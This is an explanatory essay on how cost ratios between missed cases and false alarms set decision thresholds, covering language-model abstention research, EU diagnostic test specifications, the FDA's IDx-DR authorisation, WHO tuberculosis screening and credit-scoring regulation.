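*Balancing the Scales* (2024) found that threshold adjustment gave a higher average F1 than class weights or synthetic extra cases, and left the model's probabilities unchanged. However, F1 doesn't measure cost. The sensible default is to train without weights, check calibration and then set the threshold from R. A weighted model is worth trying as an alternative, and the two should be compared on expected cost at the same R. The default also suits a legal standard because a hospital or regulator can change R later without asking the provider for a new model.

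### One ratio for different groups

A single cost ratio sets the same threshold for everyone but doesn't equalize error rates across groups. The table shows three groups of 1,000 people each, all with perfectly calibrated predictions. R is 3, so the system flags anyone whose risk is above 25%.

| Group | Predicted risks | Prevalence | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 people at 10%, 500 at 40% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
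| 2 | 900 people at 10%, 100 at 40% | 13% | 69% | 7% |
| 3 | 500 people at 20%, 500 at 30% | 25% | 40% | 47% |

Groups 1 and 2 differ only in how many people are at high risk. The system misses most of the real cases in group 2, because most of those cases are among the 900 people whose individual risk is low. It raises many more false alarms in group 1. Group 3 has the same prevalence as group 1, but the available data are less predictive of who is at risk, so both error rates are higher.

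These differences can look like discrimination and are sometimes evidence of it. Babii and colleagues cite the best-known dispute, over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Journalists at ProPublica found that the program wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants.

Babii and colleagues would address such disparities through the costs. A social planner (an imagined decision-maker who weighs everybody's welfare) could set different costs for missed cases and false alarms in each group. To change a group's decision threshold, the planner must change one cost relative to the other. Doubling both costs for a disadvantaged group leaves R and the threshold the same, but it can still affect what a limited model learns, because training then puts more weight on accuracy for that group.

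The objection to group-specific ratios is that they treat people with the same risk differently. To catch more cases in group 2, the planner would have to lower that group's threshold below 10% by raising its R above 9. The system would then flag the other 900 people in the group and find 90 more cases, but also produce 810 more false alarms. It would still not flag someone in group 1 with the same 10% risk.

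That seems defensible if an error does more harm in one group, for example because its members have less chance of getting a diagnosis elsewhere. It is harder to defend if the only aim is to make two percentages match, because at R = 3 the extra false alarms do three times as much harm as the extra cases found do good. Group 3 needs better data, because a different R would only exchange one kind of error for the other there.

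### Declining to decide

A system can also abstain and pass the case to a person. Cooper and colleagues show why this might be attractive. They trained 100 models on different samples of the COMPAS data, and all 100 agreed about one defendant but split evenly over another. In a larger run, the models split almost evenly for nearly a quarter of the people tested, so the prediction depended on which sample a model had learned from. They propose combining many models and giving no answer when the models disagree too much.

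A system can also abstain and refer a patient to a human, which has its own cost. Suppose the human is always right and each check costs a, measured in false alarms, while a missed case costs R. For a patient with risk p, the expected cost is p × R for clearing and 1 − p for flagging, so referral has the lowest expected cost when p is between a/R and 1 − a. With R = 9 and a = 0.5, the system should clear patients below about 5.6% risk, flag those above 50% and refer everyone in between. With the same R, it should never refer anyone if a check costs 0.9 or more.

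Providers can exploit a legal standard that sets no cost for abstaining. Suppose a system finds 80 of 100 real cases and misses 20, and the law requires 95% sensitivity among the cases that the system decides. If the provider makes it refer 16 of the 20 missed cases to a doctor, its sensitivity rises to 80 out of 84, just over 95%. The system would probably have to refer many healthy people too, but the rule wouldn't count those referrals. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) similarly criticizes public rankings of language models because they can't distinguish 85% accuracy with 5% abstention from 85% accuracy with 40% abstention.

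### Confidence targets for language models

When a language model is asked a factual question, the usual choice is between answering and saying "I don't know". (Refusing a harmless request is a different problem, since the model may know the answer.) Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the standard tests reward guessing, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero.

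The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, but deducting even a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

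One proposal is to state a confidence target t in the question, then give one point for a right answer, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one, and give none for abstaining. A model that is right with probability p expects to gain p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) by answering, which is positive only when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The proposal's 2025 version misprints the 3 as 2.) Suppose a missed case is a question the model declines but would have got right, and a false alarm is a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, a missed case then forgoes 1 point and a false alarm loses 3, so R = 1/3.

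Kalai and colleagues accept that the right penalty depends on the use, since an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong load limit for a lift. Stating the confidence threshold t in the question means the test designer doesn't have to guess, but it doesn't settle who should choose t when a real user hasn't specified one.

In some tests, models guess less when they are told the penalty for a wrong answer, and in others they hardly change. Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points they scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that ten other models responded even less. Those models answered almost everything even when the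 penalty was 100 points and answering made sense only above 99% confidence.

The models' stated confidence contained some of the information needed for better decisions. Wang and colleagues asked the models how confident they were and then applied the correct threshold themselves. On the hardest questions, at penalties of 10 and above, this raised GPT-5-mini's score (rescaled by the size of the penalty) from −0.537 to −0.087. No model scored above zero, though, because many wrong answers came with high stated confidence.

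A model can abstain more often without following the target. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At a target of t = 0.75, adding one line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. The models responded to the wording but not to the target. An evaluator who tested only one target would have seen frequent abstention and might have concluded that the penalty worked.

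Moon also used a separate program to decide whether to give each answer, by estimating the chance that it was right and comparing that with t. At t = 0.5, the program let through 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. The models with the extra line answered 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. The program scored higher, but it had to be calibrated on questions with known answers. When Moon calibrated it on one set of questions and used it on a harder set at t = 0.75, it scored worse than if it had answered nothing.

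Training can make a model respond to the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) first explains why an earlier attempt failed. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A popular algorithm rescales the rewards for each question to have the same average and spread. This removed most of the penalty for wrong answers that the developers had put into the reward. For example, if half of the answers are right and half are wrong, the rescaled rewards are +1 and −1, whether the penalty was 1 point or 9.

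He and colleagues stopped dividing by the spread and kept large penalties from dominating the rest of the training. As the target in the question rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their four-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model did respond to the stated cost, although 81% still falls short of a 90% target. A penalty written into a training recipe is weak evidence of how a model behaves, so a better test for a regulator is to change the stated cost and see whether the model's decisions change.

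### When people stop responding to alarms

The calculations so far assume that somebody acts on every flag. But people who hear many false alarms respond more slowly, which hospital staff call alarm fatigue. The number of real cases missed then depends on the false positive rate as well as on sensitivity.

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, during which bedside monitors raised 5,070 alarms. Of the clinical alarms, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the ordinary ward required no action. The more needless alarms a patient's monitor had produced in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to come when an alarm sounded with no clinician in the room.

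Timings taken from video are more trustworthy than nurses' recollections, but the study was observational, so a busy shift could have produced both more alarms and slower responses. Some of the delay may also have been reasonable, since the next alarm after 80 needless ones is probably needless too.

If staff ignore even a modest share of a system's flags, the choice between two systems can reverse. In the clinic with 1,000 patients, system A raises 275 flags, 95 of them correct, and system B raises 125 flags, 80 of them correct. If staff act on all of B's flags but on fewer than 84% of A's, B finds more of the sick patients despite its lower sensitivity. Suppose they act on 80% of A's flags, ignoring correct and false ones at the same rate. A's effective miss rate rises from 5% to 24%, and at R = 19 its cost rises from 275 to 600, against 425 for B. A would still do better than B against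 a minimum sensitivity measured on the software alone.

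## Who set the error limits for medical tests and devices?

A company that wants to sell an HIV antibody test in the European Union must try it on at least 500 infected blood samples, and the test must detect all of them. In the United States, the company behind the first AI system to diagnose a disease without a doctor found no such number in the law, so it discussed its trial's error limits with the regulator. No one stated a cost ratio R in either case.

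### The European limits for HIV tests

The European Commission set the HIV limits in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022), which covers high-risk laboratory tests, including those for several infections that can spread through donated blood. The Commission wrote it for test kits, not AI, but it shows how a law can set numerical limits on both missed cases and false alarms.

A first-line test is the first test run on a sample, and a positive result may lead to a confirmatory test. A first-line HIV antibody test must correctly identify every positive sample in a trial of at least 400 with HIV-1 and 100 with HIV-2, the rarer type of the virus. It must also reach a specificity of 99.5% in at least 5,000 unselected blood donors.

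A maker therefore fails with one missed infection but passes with 25 false alarms, not counting any that disappear when it repeats the test. No gain in specificity can make up for the miss, as if R were infinite. The 99.5% minimum for specificity still stops makers from finding every infection by flagging nearly everybody. The imbalance makes sense for donated blood because a missed infection can spread to whoever receives the blood, whereas a false alarm may waste a donation, require a confirmatory test and frighten the donor.

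The rule about finding every sample has an exception for the infections that a test is most likely to miss. In the earliest stage of infection, the virus is already in the blood but antibody tests don't yet detect it. Makers must include at least 40 samples from this stage, but the rule sets no minimum percentage for detecting them and only requires that sensitivity "represent the state of the art".

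### What a perfect score on 500 samples proves

A test that detects HIV in all 500 samples may still miss some infections. If its true miss rate is m, the chance that it detects all 500 is (1 − m)^500, which falls to 5% when m is about 0.6%. A perfect score therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 0.6% (roughly 3 divided by the number of samples). The evidence is weaker for each virus separately, because 400 samples rule out only miss rates above about 0.75% for HIV-1, and 100 samples rule out only those above about 3% for HIV-2. All these figures are calculated as if the samples were drawn at random, but makers must deliberately collect different subtypes and stages of disease.

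The rule also rejects some very good tests. A test that misses one in 1,000 infections has a 61% chance of passing with 500 samples, but only a 37% chance with 1,000. A maker that tests more samples than the law requires therefore makes its product more likely to fail.

The specificity limit has a different statistical weakness, because the Commission compares only the observed specificity with it. A test whose actual false positive rate is exactly 0.5% will pass a little more than half the time with 5,000 donors, and so will some slightly worse tests. The Commission could have required a confidence interval that excludes specificities below 99.5%.

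### Looser limits for COVID-19

The same regulation allows far more missed cases in its annex on SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Antigen tests detect proteins of the virus, and antibody tests detect the body's response to it.

| Test | Minimum sensitivity | Minimum specificity |
|---|---|---|
| HIV antibody, first-line | every sample | 99.5% |
| COVID-19 antibody, over 21 days after symptoms began | 90% | above 99% |
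| COVID-19 antigen, laboratory | above 85% | above 99% |
| COVID-19 antigen, rapid | above 80% | above 98% |

Suppose 500 people in a group of 10,000 have COVID-19. A rapid antigen test that just meets its limits would miss 100 of them and raise 190 false alarms, while a laboratory antigen test that just meets its own would miss 75 and raise 95. The laboratory test makes fewer of both errors, so no value of R can explain why the rapid test may have lower limits. The Commission must have valued something besides the two errors, presumably speed and convenience. That could be a good reason, since a result within minutes can keep an infected person away from others, but the regulation does not give this explanation.

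Passing also requires less evidence. Makers need only 100 positive samples, all from the first week of symptoms, and sensitivity is measured against a more sensitive laboratory method that detects the virus's genetic material. A rapid test with a true sensitivity of 75% would find more than 80 of 100 samples about one time in ten. The exact limit is also unclear, because the main table requires more than 80% while a footnote to it gives at least 80%. A test that found exactly 80 of the 100 samples would meet only the footnote's limit.

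For confirmatory COVID-19 antibody tests, the error to avoid is a false alarm. These tests must produce no false positives in at least 400 uninfected people, half of them hospital patients, but they may return "indeterminate" for both infected and uninfected samples. On their own, these criteria would pass a device that never gave a definite result, as would a sensitivity limit that ignores abstentions. A general duty to compare every new device with a state-of-the-art one should close this loophole.

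### How the Commission chose the European numbers

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, passed the main law on laboratory diagnostics in 2017. The law lets the Commission add detailed specifications where no suitable standard exists or public health is at stake. The Commission then consulted the Medical Device Coordination Group, a group of experts from national authorities, and obtained a favourable opinion from a committee of member-state representatives. Parliament did not vote on the HIV numbers. Under the older system, it had a right to examine specifications, but officials once overlooked that right and the Commission had to reissue one revision because of the "administrative error", according to RAJ Devices' *EU re-issues new common technical specifications for IVDs*.

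The Commission explains in the recitals that it took over specifications from 2002 and updated them to reflect the state of the art. This suggests that the limits follow what good existing tests can do. That is a sensible way to keep poor tests off the market, because there's little reason to admit a product that misses infections its competitors find. But it doesn't settle which error rates are worth achieving. If better technology makes the limits stricter, the implied trade-off between the errors changes too, even if nobody has changed their mind about how bad each error is.

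Industry could comment on the draft until 9 March 2022, according to the law firm Bristows' *European Commission consults on draft common specifications* (2022). The trade news site MedTech Dive reported that the trade association MedTech Europe complained mainly about the supply of samples. MedTech Europe said one rare type of hepatitis C sample was apparently impossible to obtain and warned that such demands could interrupt the supply of tests. The Commission kept the requirement, as well as the draft's option for makers to justify a missing type. Its only change to a disputed passage on hepatitis B was to replace "sampling" with "specimen taking". None of the objections in the news report concerned how many false alarms a missed infection is worth.

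In August 2024, the European Commission proposed changes in its draft *Commission Implementing Regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2024). The annexes would leave the HIV antibody limits unchanged and set new pairs of sensitivity and specificity limits for other infections. Malaria antibody tests would need 99.5% on both. Tests for the parasite *Toxoplasma* would need 99% on both for the antibodies that show past infection, but only 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity for a type of antibody that appears early. According to RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, the Commission said it proposed the changes because of the danger these infections pose to public health and the lack of harmonised standards. In April 2026, the Commission still listed only the original regulation among its adopted specifications.

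A government may also adopt error limits that another body chose. The UK Government's *Summary of consultation questions on common specification requirements* proposes making COVID-19 tests in Britain meet the EU specifications. Respondents could answer "yes", "no" or "no opinion" only to the whole package, so the government learned little about what they thought of 80% sensitivity.

### The limits for IDx-DR

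Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and untreated damage can lead to blindness. IDx-DR is an AI system that looks for this damage in photographs of the retina taken in a primary care clinic. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, it recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018, making it the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that could legally be used in the country without a clinician checking its interpretation.

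The evidence came from Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics and compared IDx-DR's results with gradings by a specialist reading centre, which had better photographs and additional scans. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. IDx-DR found 173 and missed 25. It also needlessly referred 65 of the other 621 people.

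According to the published results, the trial's "superiority endpoints" were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the team had previously discussed them with the FDA. Medicine Iowa, a magazine from the university where the system originated, reports years of such discussions. The company, IDx, paid for the trial, and the lead author was a director and shareholder.

After adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2%, with a confidence interval from 81.8% to 91.2%. The trial therefore didn't show that the true sensitivity was above 85%, but the protocol didn't require that. The trial had to reject the hypotheses that sensitivity was 75% and specificity was 77.5%. The higher figures, 85% and 82.5%, were the alternative hypothesis, which statisticians use to calculate how many patients a trial needs. The team calculated that it needed 149 people with the disease and 682 without it to have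 at least an 85% chance of success.

For IDx-DR to succeed, the lower confidence bounds for its sensitivity and specificity had to exceed 75% and 77.5%, respectively. An ordinary binomial calculation suggests that about 161 correct results among the 198 cases would have been enough for sensitivity, so the device could have missed about 12 more people and still passed. Abràmoff and colleagues' worst-case check shows that success depended on the lower bound rather than on reaching 85% sensitivity. When they assumed that the software was wrong about everyone whose specialist grading was missing, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, but they still counted the trial as a success because the lower bound was 76.7%.

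Abràmoff and colleagues explain the higher pair only briefly, writing that the figures reflected "anticipated enrollment numbers, and pre-specified regulatory requirements". The number of patients a company can recruit is a practical constraint on a trial, and it doesn't establish how many needless referrals are as bad as one missed case. Citing regulatory requirements leaves open how the regulator set them.

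### The cost ratios that favour IDx-DR

The trial's results can at least show which values of R make the device worth using. Referring all 819 people would have missed nobody and caused 621 needless referrals. Referring no one would have missed 198 cases. If a missed case is as bad as R needless referrals, IDx-DR's 25 missed cases and 65 needless referrals are together as bad as 25R + 65 needless referrals. This is better than referring everyone if 25R + 65 < 621, so R must be below about 22, and better than referring no one if 25R + 65 < 198R, so R must be above about 0.4.

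The same calculation for the two pairs of limits shows how much each would guarantee in a group like this one.

| Performance | Missed cases | Needless referrals | Beats both simple policies for R between |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR's actual result | 25 | 65 | 0.4 and 22 |
| 85% sensitivity, 82.5% specificity | 30 | 109 | 0.6 and 17 |
| 75% sensitivity, 77.5% specificity | 50 | 140 | 0.9 and 10 |

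For anyone who thinks a missed case is more than ten times as bad as a needless referral, referring everyone would be better than using a device that barely exceeded the lowest pair.

The disease was probably more common in the sample than among the clinics' usual patients. Partway through the trial, the team began recruiting people with high blood sugar to find enough cases. Of the 500 people in the analysis who joined without this extra selection, 97 (19%) had the disease, compared with 24% of the whole sample. In a clinic where 10% of patients have it, the device would be worth using for R between about 1.1 and 64 if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. A doctor who sets R at 30 should therefore prefer to refer everyone in the trial but use the device in that clinic.

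A single R also gives every missed case the same weight, though some are more serious than others. Judged by the reading centre's photographs, 38 people had sight-threatening disease, and IDx-DR found 37 of them. When the team added cases visible only on the extra scans, IDx-DR had found 47 of 51. Most of the 25 missed cases were therefore less urgent, and for slow-moving disease a repeat test a year later may be soon enough.

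Neither error rate includes the 33 people for whom the software gave no result because their photographs weren't good enough. The reading centre found disease in ten of them. According to the device's label, doctors should retest or refer such patients. If doctors had referred all 33, sensitivity would have been 88.0% and specificity 86.3%, and needless referrals would have risen from 65 to 88.

### How the FDA weighed the errors

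Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a page by a consultancy for device makers, reproduces the FDA's decision summary. The FDA called missed cases the principal risk. It thought a needless referral might contribute to alarm fatigue but posed no significant risk to the patient, because people with diabetes should see an eye specialist every year anyway.

Taken literally, that argument undermines the case for the device. If needless referrals do almost no harm, R is very large, and at any R above 22, referring everyone in the trial's population would have been better than using the device. The FDA's conclusion still holds because many patients don't go for eye examinations. Abràmoff and colleagues cite evidence that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule.

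If half of patients see a specialist when their doctors advise everyone to go, the device would lead to more diagnoses than that advice as long as more than about 57% of the people it flags go. This assumes that specialists recognise the disease equally well in both groups. A positive result would probably persuade at least that many, but the trial only compared the software's answers with the reading centre's and did not test whether patients followed the advice. The device's benefit depends on this attendance rate at least as much as on a few percentage points of sensitivity.

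The FDA also noted that the application contained no specific information on patients' perspectives. The company and the agency had weighed missed cases against false alarms without evidence of how people with diabetes would weigh them.

### What later devices have to show

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it created a new category, "retinal diagnostic software device", with special controls that later products in the category must also meet. Makers must measure sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive values, and give a confidence interval for each. They must also test the software under realistic conditions, print the test results on the label and train users. The controls set no minimum for any of these measures and assign no weight to missed cases or false alarms.

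Without a legal minimum, makers can measure new products against earlier ones. The maker of IDx-DR obtained clearance for an updated version in 2022 by showing "substantial equivalence" to its predecessor. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reports a sensitivity of 87.69% and a specificity of 90.07%, based on a new analysis of data from the original trial. The company's earlier result, reached under limits it had discussed with the FDA, thus became the standard for its next product.

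The same controls also allow a different balance between missed cases and false alarms. Innolitics reports that EyeArt, a competing product that the FDA cleared in 2020, had a sensitivity between 92.9% and 100% and a specificity between 85.2% and 92.0%, depending on the group of patients. Even at the lowest figure in each range, EyeArt would do better than IDx-DR when R is above about 2.5 in a population like the one in the IDx-DR trial. The comparison is rough because the two companies tested different patients, but a clinic with a view on R could use it to choose between the products.

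A later trial of an improved IDx-DR system shows how much a sensitivity figure depends on the definition of a real case. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, published in December 2024, reports that the software found 97.3% of diseased eyes by one reference standard and 79.6% by a stricter one. Per patient, under the stricter standard, its sensitivity was 81.5% and its specificity 82.2%. Both are below the 2018 trial's 85% and 82.5%, yet the new trial also met its endpoints. A law that required "at least 85% sensitivity" without naming the reference standard would let makers choose the easier one.

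The FDA's general guidance doesn't set a relative weight for missed cases and false alarms either. Its 2019 guidance on benefits and risks tells reviewers to consider the harm from both kinds of error and allows for evidence on patients' preferences. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that makers report performance with its uncertainty and for relevant subgroups of patients. That would help a buyer calculate the cost of a device's errors at a chosen R, but the draft doesn't specify a value for R.

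Shrestha (2025), writing for the consultancy Innolitics, analysed 784 FDA clearances of AI devices and suggested that makers use 80% for both sensitivity and specificity as a starting point, and justify their figures from special controls and earlier products. This is advice on getting clearance, and the FDA isn't bound by it. Equal percentages allow more false alarms per missed case the rarer the disease is, which is a flaw in a default for very different diseases.

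### Leaving the threshold to local users

Another option is to approve the software and let its users set the decision threshold. The World Health Organization (WHO) did this for tuberculosis. In 2021 it recommended allowing software to replace human readers in looking for signs of the disease on chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over. People whose X-rays score above the threshold go on to a laboratory test. WHO left the choice of threshold to each health programme and, with its partners, published a toolkit to help programmes choose one by running a small local study.

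In 2014, WHO had published a target of at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for tests of this kind. If a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis, a threshold that gives exactly those rates would find 90 cases and send 2,970 people without the disease for laboratory tests. A higher threshold that gives 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity would find 80 cases, with 1,485 false alarms. The lower threshold finds ten more cases but produces 1,485 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if R is above about 149.

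Where 3% of people have tuberculosis, the same change of threshold finds 30 more cases for 1,455 more false alarms, and the break-even falls to about 49 false alarms per extra case found. This effect of prevalence is the best argument for setting the threshold locally. Software also varies, and a new version of a product can score the same X-rays differently, so a single threshold set by WHO could soon be out of date.

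The drawback is that a programme can end up setting its threshold according to its local budget rather than a judgement about harm. In the first example, the higher threshold requires 1,565 laboratory tests and the lower one 3,060. A programme that can afford only 2,000 has to choose the higher threshold, even if its doctors think a missed case is as bad as 500 false alarms. People with the same X-ray and the same score may then get a laboratory test in one district and be sent home without one in another.

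## Why do credit-scoring rules leave the weights to the lender?

A bank that scores loan applicants chooses its own decision threshold, as the tuberculosis programmes do, but it can use its own accounts to work out what each type of error costs it. Credit models predict default, so a false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a false negative is an approved borrower who defaults. The refused applicant also loses something, but neither US nor EU law specifies how much weight the bank must give that loss.

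### From an interest margin to a cut-off

Suppose a bank is considering a two-year loan of €10,000. If the borrower repays, the bank earns €500 after its funding and running costs. If the borrower defaults, the bank recovers a quarter of the money and loses €7,500. One default therefore costs the bank as much as refusing 15 borrowers who would have repaid. This ratio, R, is 15, so the bank should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 1/(1 + R), or 6.25%. If competition halved the profit to €250, R would double to 30 and the cut-off would fall to 3.2%.

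A bank that refuses one applicant can lend the money to another, and *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (2015) includes this in its cost formula. If the replacement borrower has a 5% risk of default, the bank can expect to earn €100 from them, so refusing a sound borrower costs only €400. The formula doesn't add this €100 to the cost of a default, although refusing a bad borrower also frees the money. Adding it makes R 19 and the cut-off exactly 5%, as it should be, because the bank should refuse anyone riskier than the person it could lend to instead.

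*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) uses the same formula, and neither paper includes any loss to the applicant. If a sound borrower whom the bank refuses pays €1,000 more in interest elsewhere, adding that to the bank's original €500 cuts R from 15 to 5 and raises the cut-off to 16.7%. If a borrower who defaults also loses €3,000 through fees and a damaged credit record, including that loss raises R to 7 and lowers the cut-off to 12.5%. These amounts are invented, and the real ones must vary a lot, since someone who can't get a car loan may also lose a job.

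An applicant with a 10% risk falls between the two cut-offs. On average the bank would lose €300 on the loan and the applicant would gain €600. A law that imposed the 12.5% cut-off would require the bank to make loans on which it expects to lose money. The bank could instead charge more. A profit of about €833 on each repaid loan would cover the defaults at this level of risk, and the borrower would still pay less than elsewhere. The best reason for leaving R to the lender seems to be that the lender bears most of the loss and can often change the price instead of refusing the loan. The argument is weaker where a cap on interest rates rules out the higher price, or where the higher price pushes people into default.

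### The 5-to-1 ratio in the German credit data

The best-known published cost ratio for lending comes from a teaching and research dataset. It covers 1,000 loans that a regional bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975, of which 700 went well and 300 badly. Hans Hofmann of the University of Hamburg supplied the data to Statlog, a European project that compared learning algorithms, and the ratio came with them. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) sets the cost of accepting a bad customer at 5 and of rejecting a good one at 1. Its only explanation is that the first mistake is worse, with no interest rate or loss on default from which to derive the 5. A course sheet from MIT OpenCourseWare later expressed the ratio in money, as a gain of 100 marks on a good loan and a loss of 500 on a bad one.

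Elkan called this cost matrix economically unreasonable, as *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a software guide, mentions while using it anyway. A bank that refuses someone has the same cash whether or not that person would have repaid, but the matrix assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. Elkan was right about this, but correcting it doesn't change the decisions. Under either accounting, lending instead of refusing gains 1 if the customer is good and loses 5 if the customer is bad, so the cut-off is a one-in-six chance that the customer is bad.

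Zonneveldt, Korb and Nicholson (2010), in *Bayesian network classifiers for the German credit data*, called the matrix "clearly inadequate" because a repaid loan earns nothing in it. Their first replacement gave the bank 1 for a repaid loan but still charged it 1 for refusing a good customer. This counted the same profit twice and cut R to 2.5. Their preferred version also doubled the cost of a default, which brought R back to 5 and restored the original cut-off.

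They also concluded that under the original matrix none of their models significantly beat granting every loan. That can't be right, because granting every loan costs 1.5 units per applicant (300 defaults at 5 units each, spread over 1,000 applicants), while their models cost between 0.64 and 0.68. The models barely beat refusing every applicant, which costs 0.70.

Refusing everybody does so well only because the sample has a far higher share of bad loans than the bank really had. In the Statlog comparison, 12 of 22 algorithms did worse than that policy, mostly because they ignored the costs. In *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-consistency* (2025), adjusting an ordinary model's decision threshold to the 5-to-1 ratio cut its average cost from 0.756 to 0.626, while its accuracy fell from 72.0% to 61.9%. Without the adjustment, the model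 had a higher average cost than refusing everybody.

If 5% of a bank's real borrowers default, lending to everyone costs 0.25 per applicant and refusing everyone costs 0.95, which reverses the ranking of the two policies. For such a bank, a model trained on the 30% sample would also overstate the odds of default about eightfold. Applying the one-in-six cut-off to the model's raw scores would in effect treat a default as 41 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

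The dataset is also used in research on fairness. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, found it in 35 of the articles they surveyed, which made it the third most popular dataset in the field. Many researchers use it to compare men with women, but the data don't allow this. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release, single men share a code with women who are or have been married. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still sorts the borrowers into men and women. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) instead uses the data to check records against people's descriptions of themselves, and argues that the data's age and skewed sampling matter less for that purpose. Neither use provides evidence about what a default or a refusal costs anyone today.

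### What "statistically sound" means in US law

American law sets a standard for credit-scoring systems but no ratio between the costs of missed cases and false alarms. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, defines an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the developer must compare creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, use accepted statistical methods, and build the system to serve the creditor's "legitimate business interests". These include keeping down bad debts and expenses, in line with the creditor's own business judgment. The lender must also revalidate the system from time to time.

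The regulation directs the developer to consider the lender's costs and lets the lender decide what they are. The lender also checks the system, and if it bought the system from someone else, it must test it against its own customers once it has enough data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.2*, suggests checking the rate of late payment in each score band and whether recent applicants still resemble those in the development data. A system could pass both checks whether its cut-off is 2% or 20%.

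BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* explains that the soundness standard matters only to lenders that want to score an applicant's age. The Federal Reserve (2010) told Congress that age is the one protected characteristic that a scoring system may consider, and only if the system is validated. An automated system that leaves age out can fail the soundness standard and still be legal, because the regulation then classes it as "judgmental".

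### Capital rules and cautious estimates

Bank supervisors check default models more closely, for a different reason. Under the international Basel rules, a bank with permission can use its own default estimates to calculate how much capital it needs to absorb losses. If the estimates are too low, the bank may fail and depositors or taxpayers may bear the losses, while estimates that are too high make the bank hold more capital than it needs.

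The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires banks to add a "margin of conservatism" to their best estimates, and the margin must be larger when the likely error is larger. Suppose 200 of 10,000 similar loans defaulted. The best estimate of the default rate is 2%, and a cautious bank might use the upper end of a one-sided 90% confidence interval, about 2.2%. With 20 defaults among 1,000 loans, the best estimate is the same, but the upper end is about 2.6%. The regulation doesn't specify which confidence level to use.

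A unit inside the bank, independent of the model's developers, compares predicted with actual defaults at least once a year. The supervisor must approve the model before the bank can use it to calculate capital requirements. For the largest euro-area banks, the supervisor is the European Central Bank (ECB). It asks for the AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks borrowers by risk, and for a calibration test that detects only estimates that are too low, so a model that overstates everyone's risk would pass.

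This does weight two errors unequally, but they are errors in estimating a group's default rate, and the bank still decides whom to refuse. Any effect on applicants is indirect. If the extra capital raises the cost of the €10,000 loan by €50, the bank's profit falls to €450, R rises from 15 to 16.7, and the cut-off drops to 5.7%. The caution meant to protect depositors then leads the bank to refuse a few more applicants who would have repaid.

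### Explanation and human review after SCHUFA

In Europe, applicants have procedural rights against an automated refusal. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. Credit agencies used to be able to answer that they only produced the score and the bank made the decision, but the bank often couldn't explain the score.

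The Court of Justice of the European Union closed that gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency disclosed the applicant's score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weighting as trade secrets. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (as quoted by Michalsons). Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allows such scoring.

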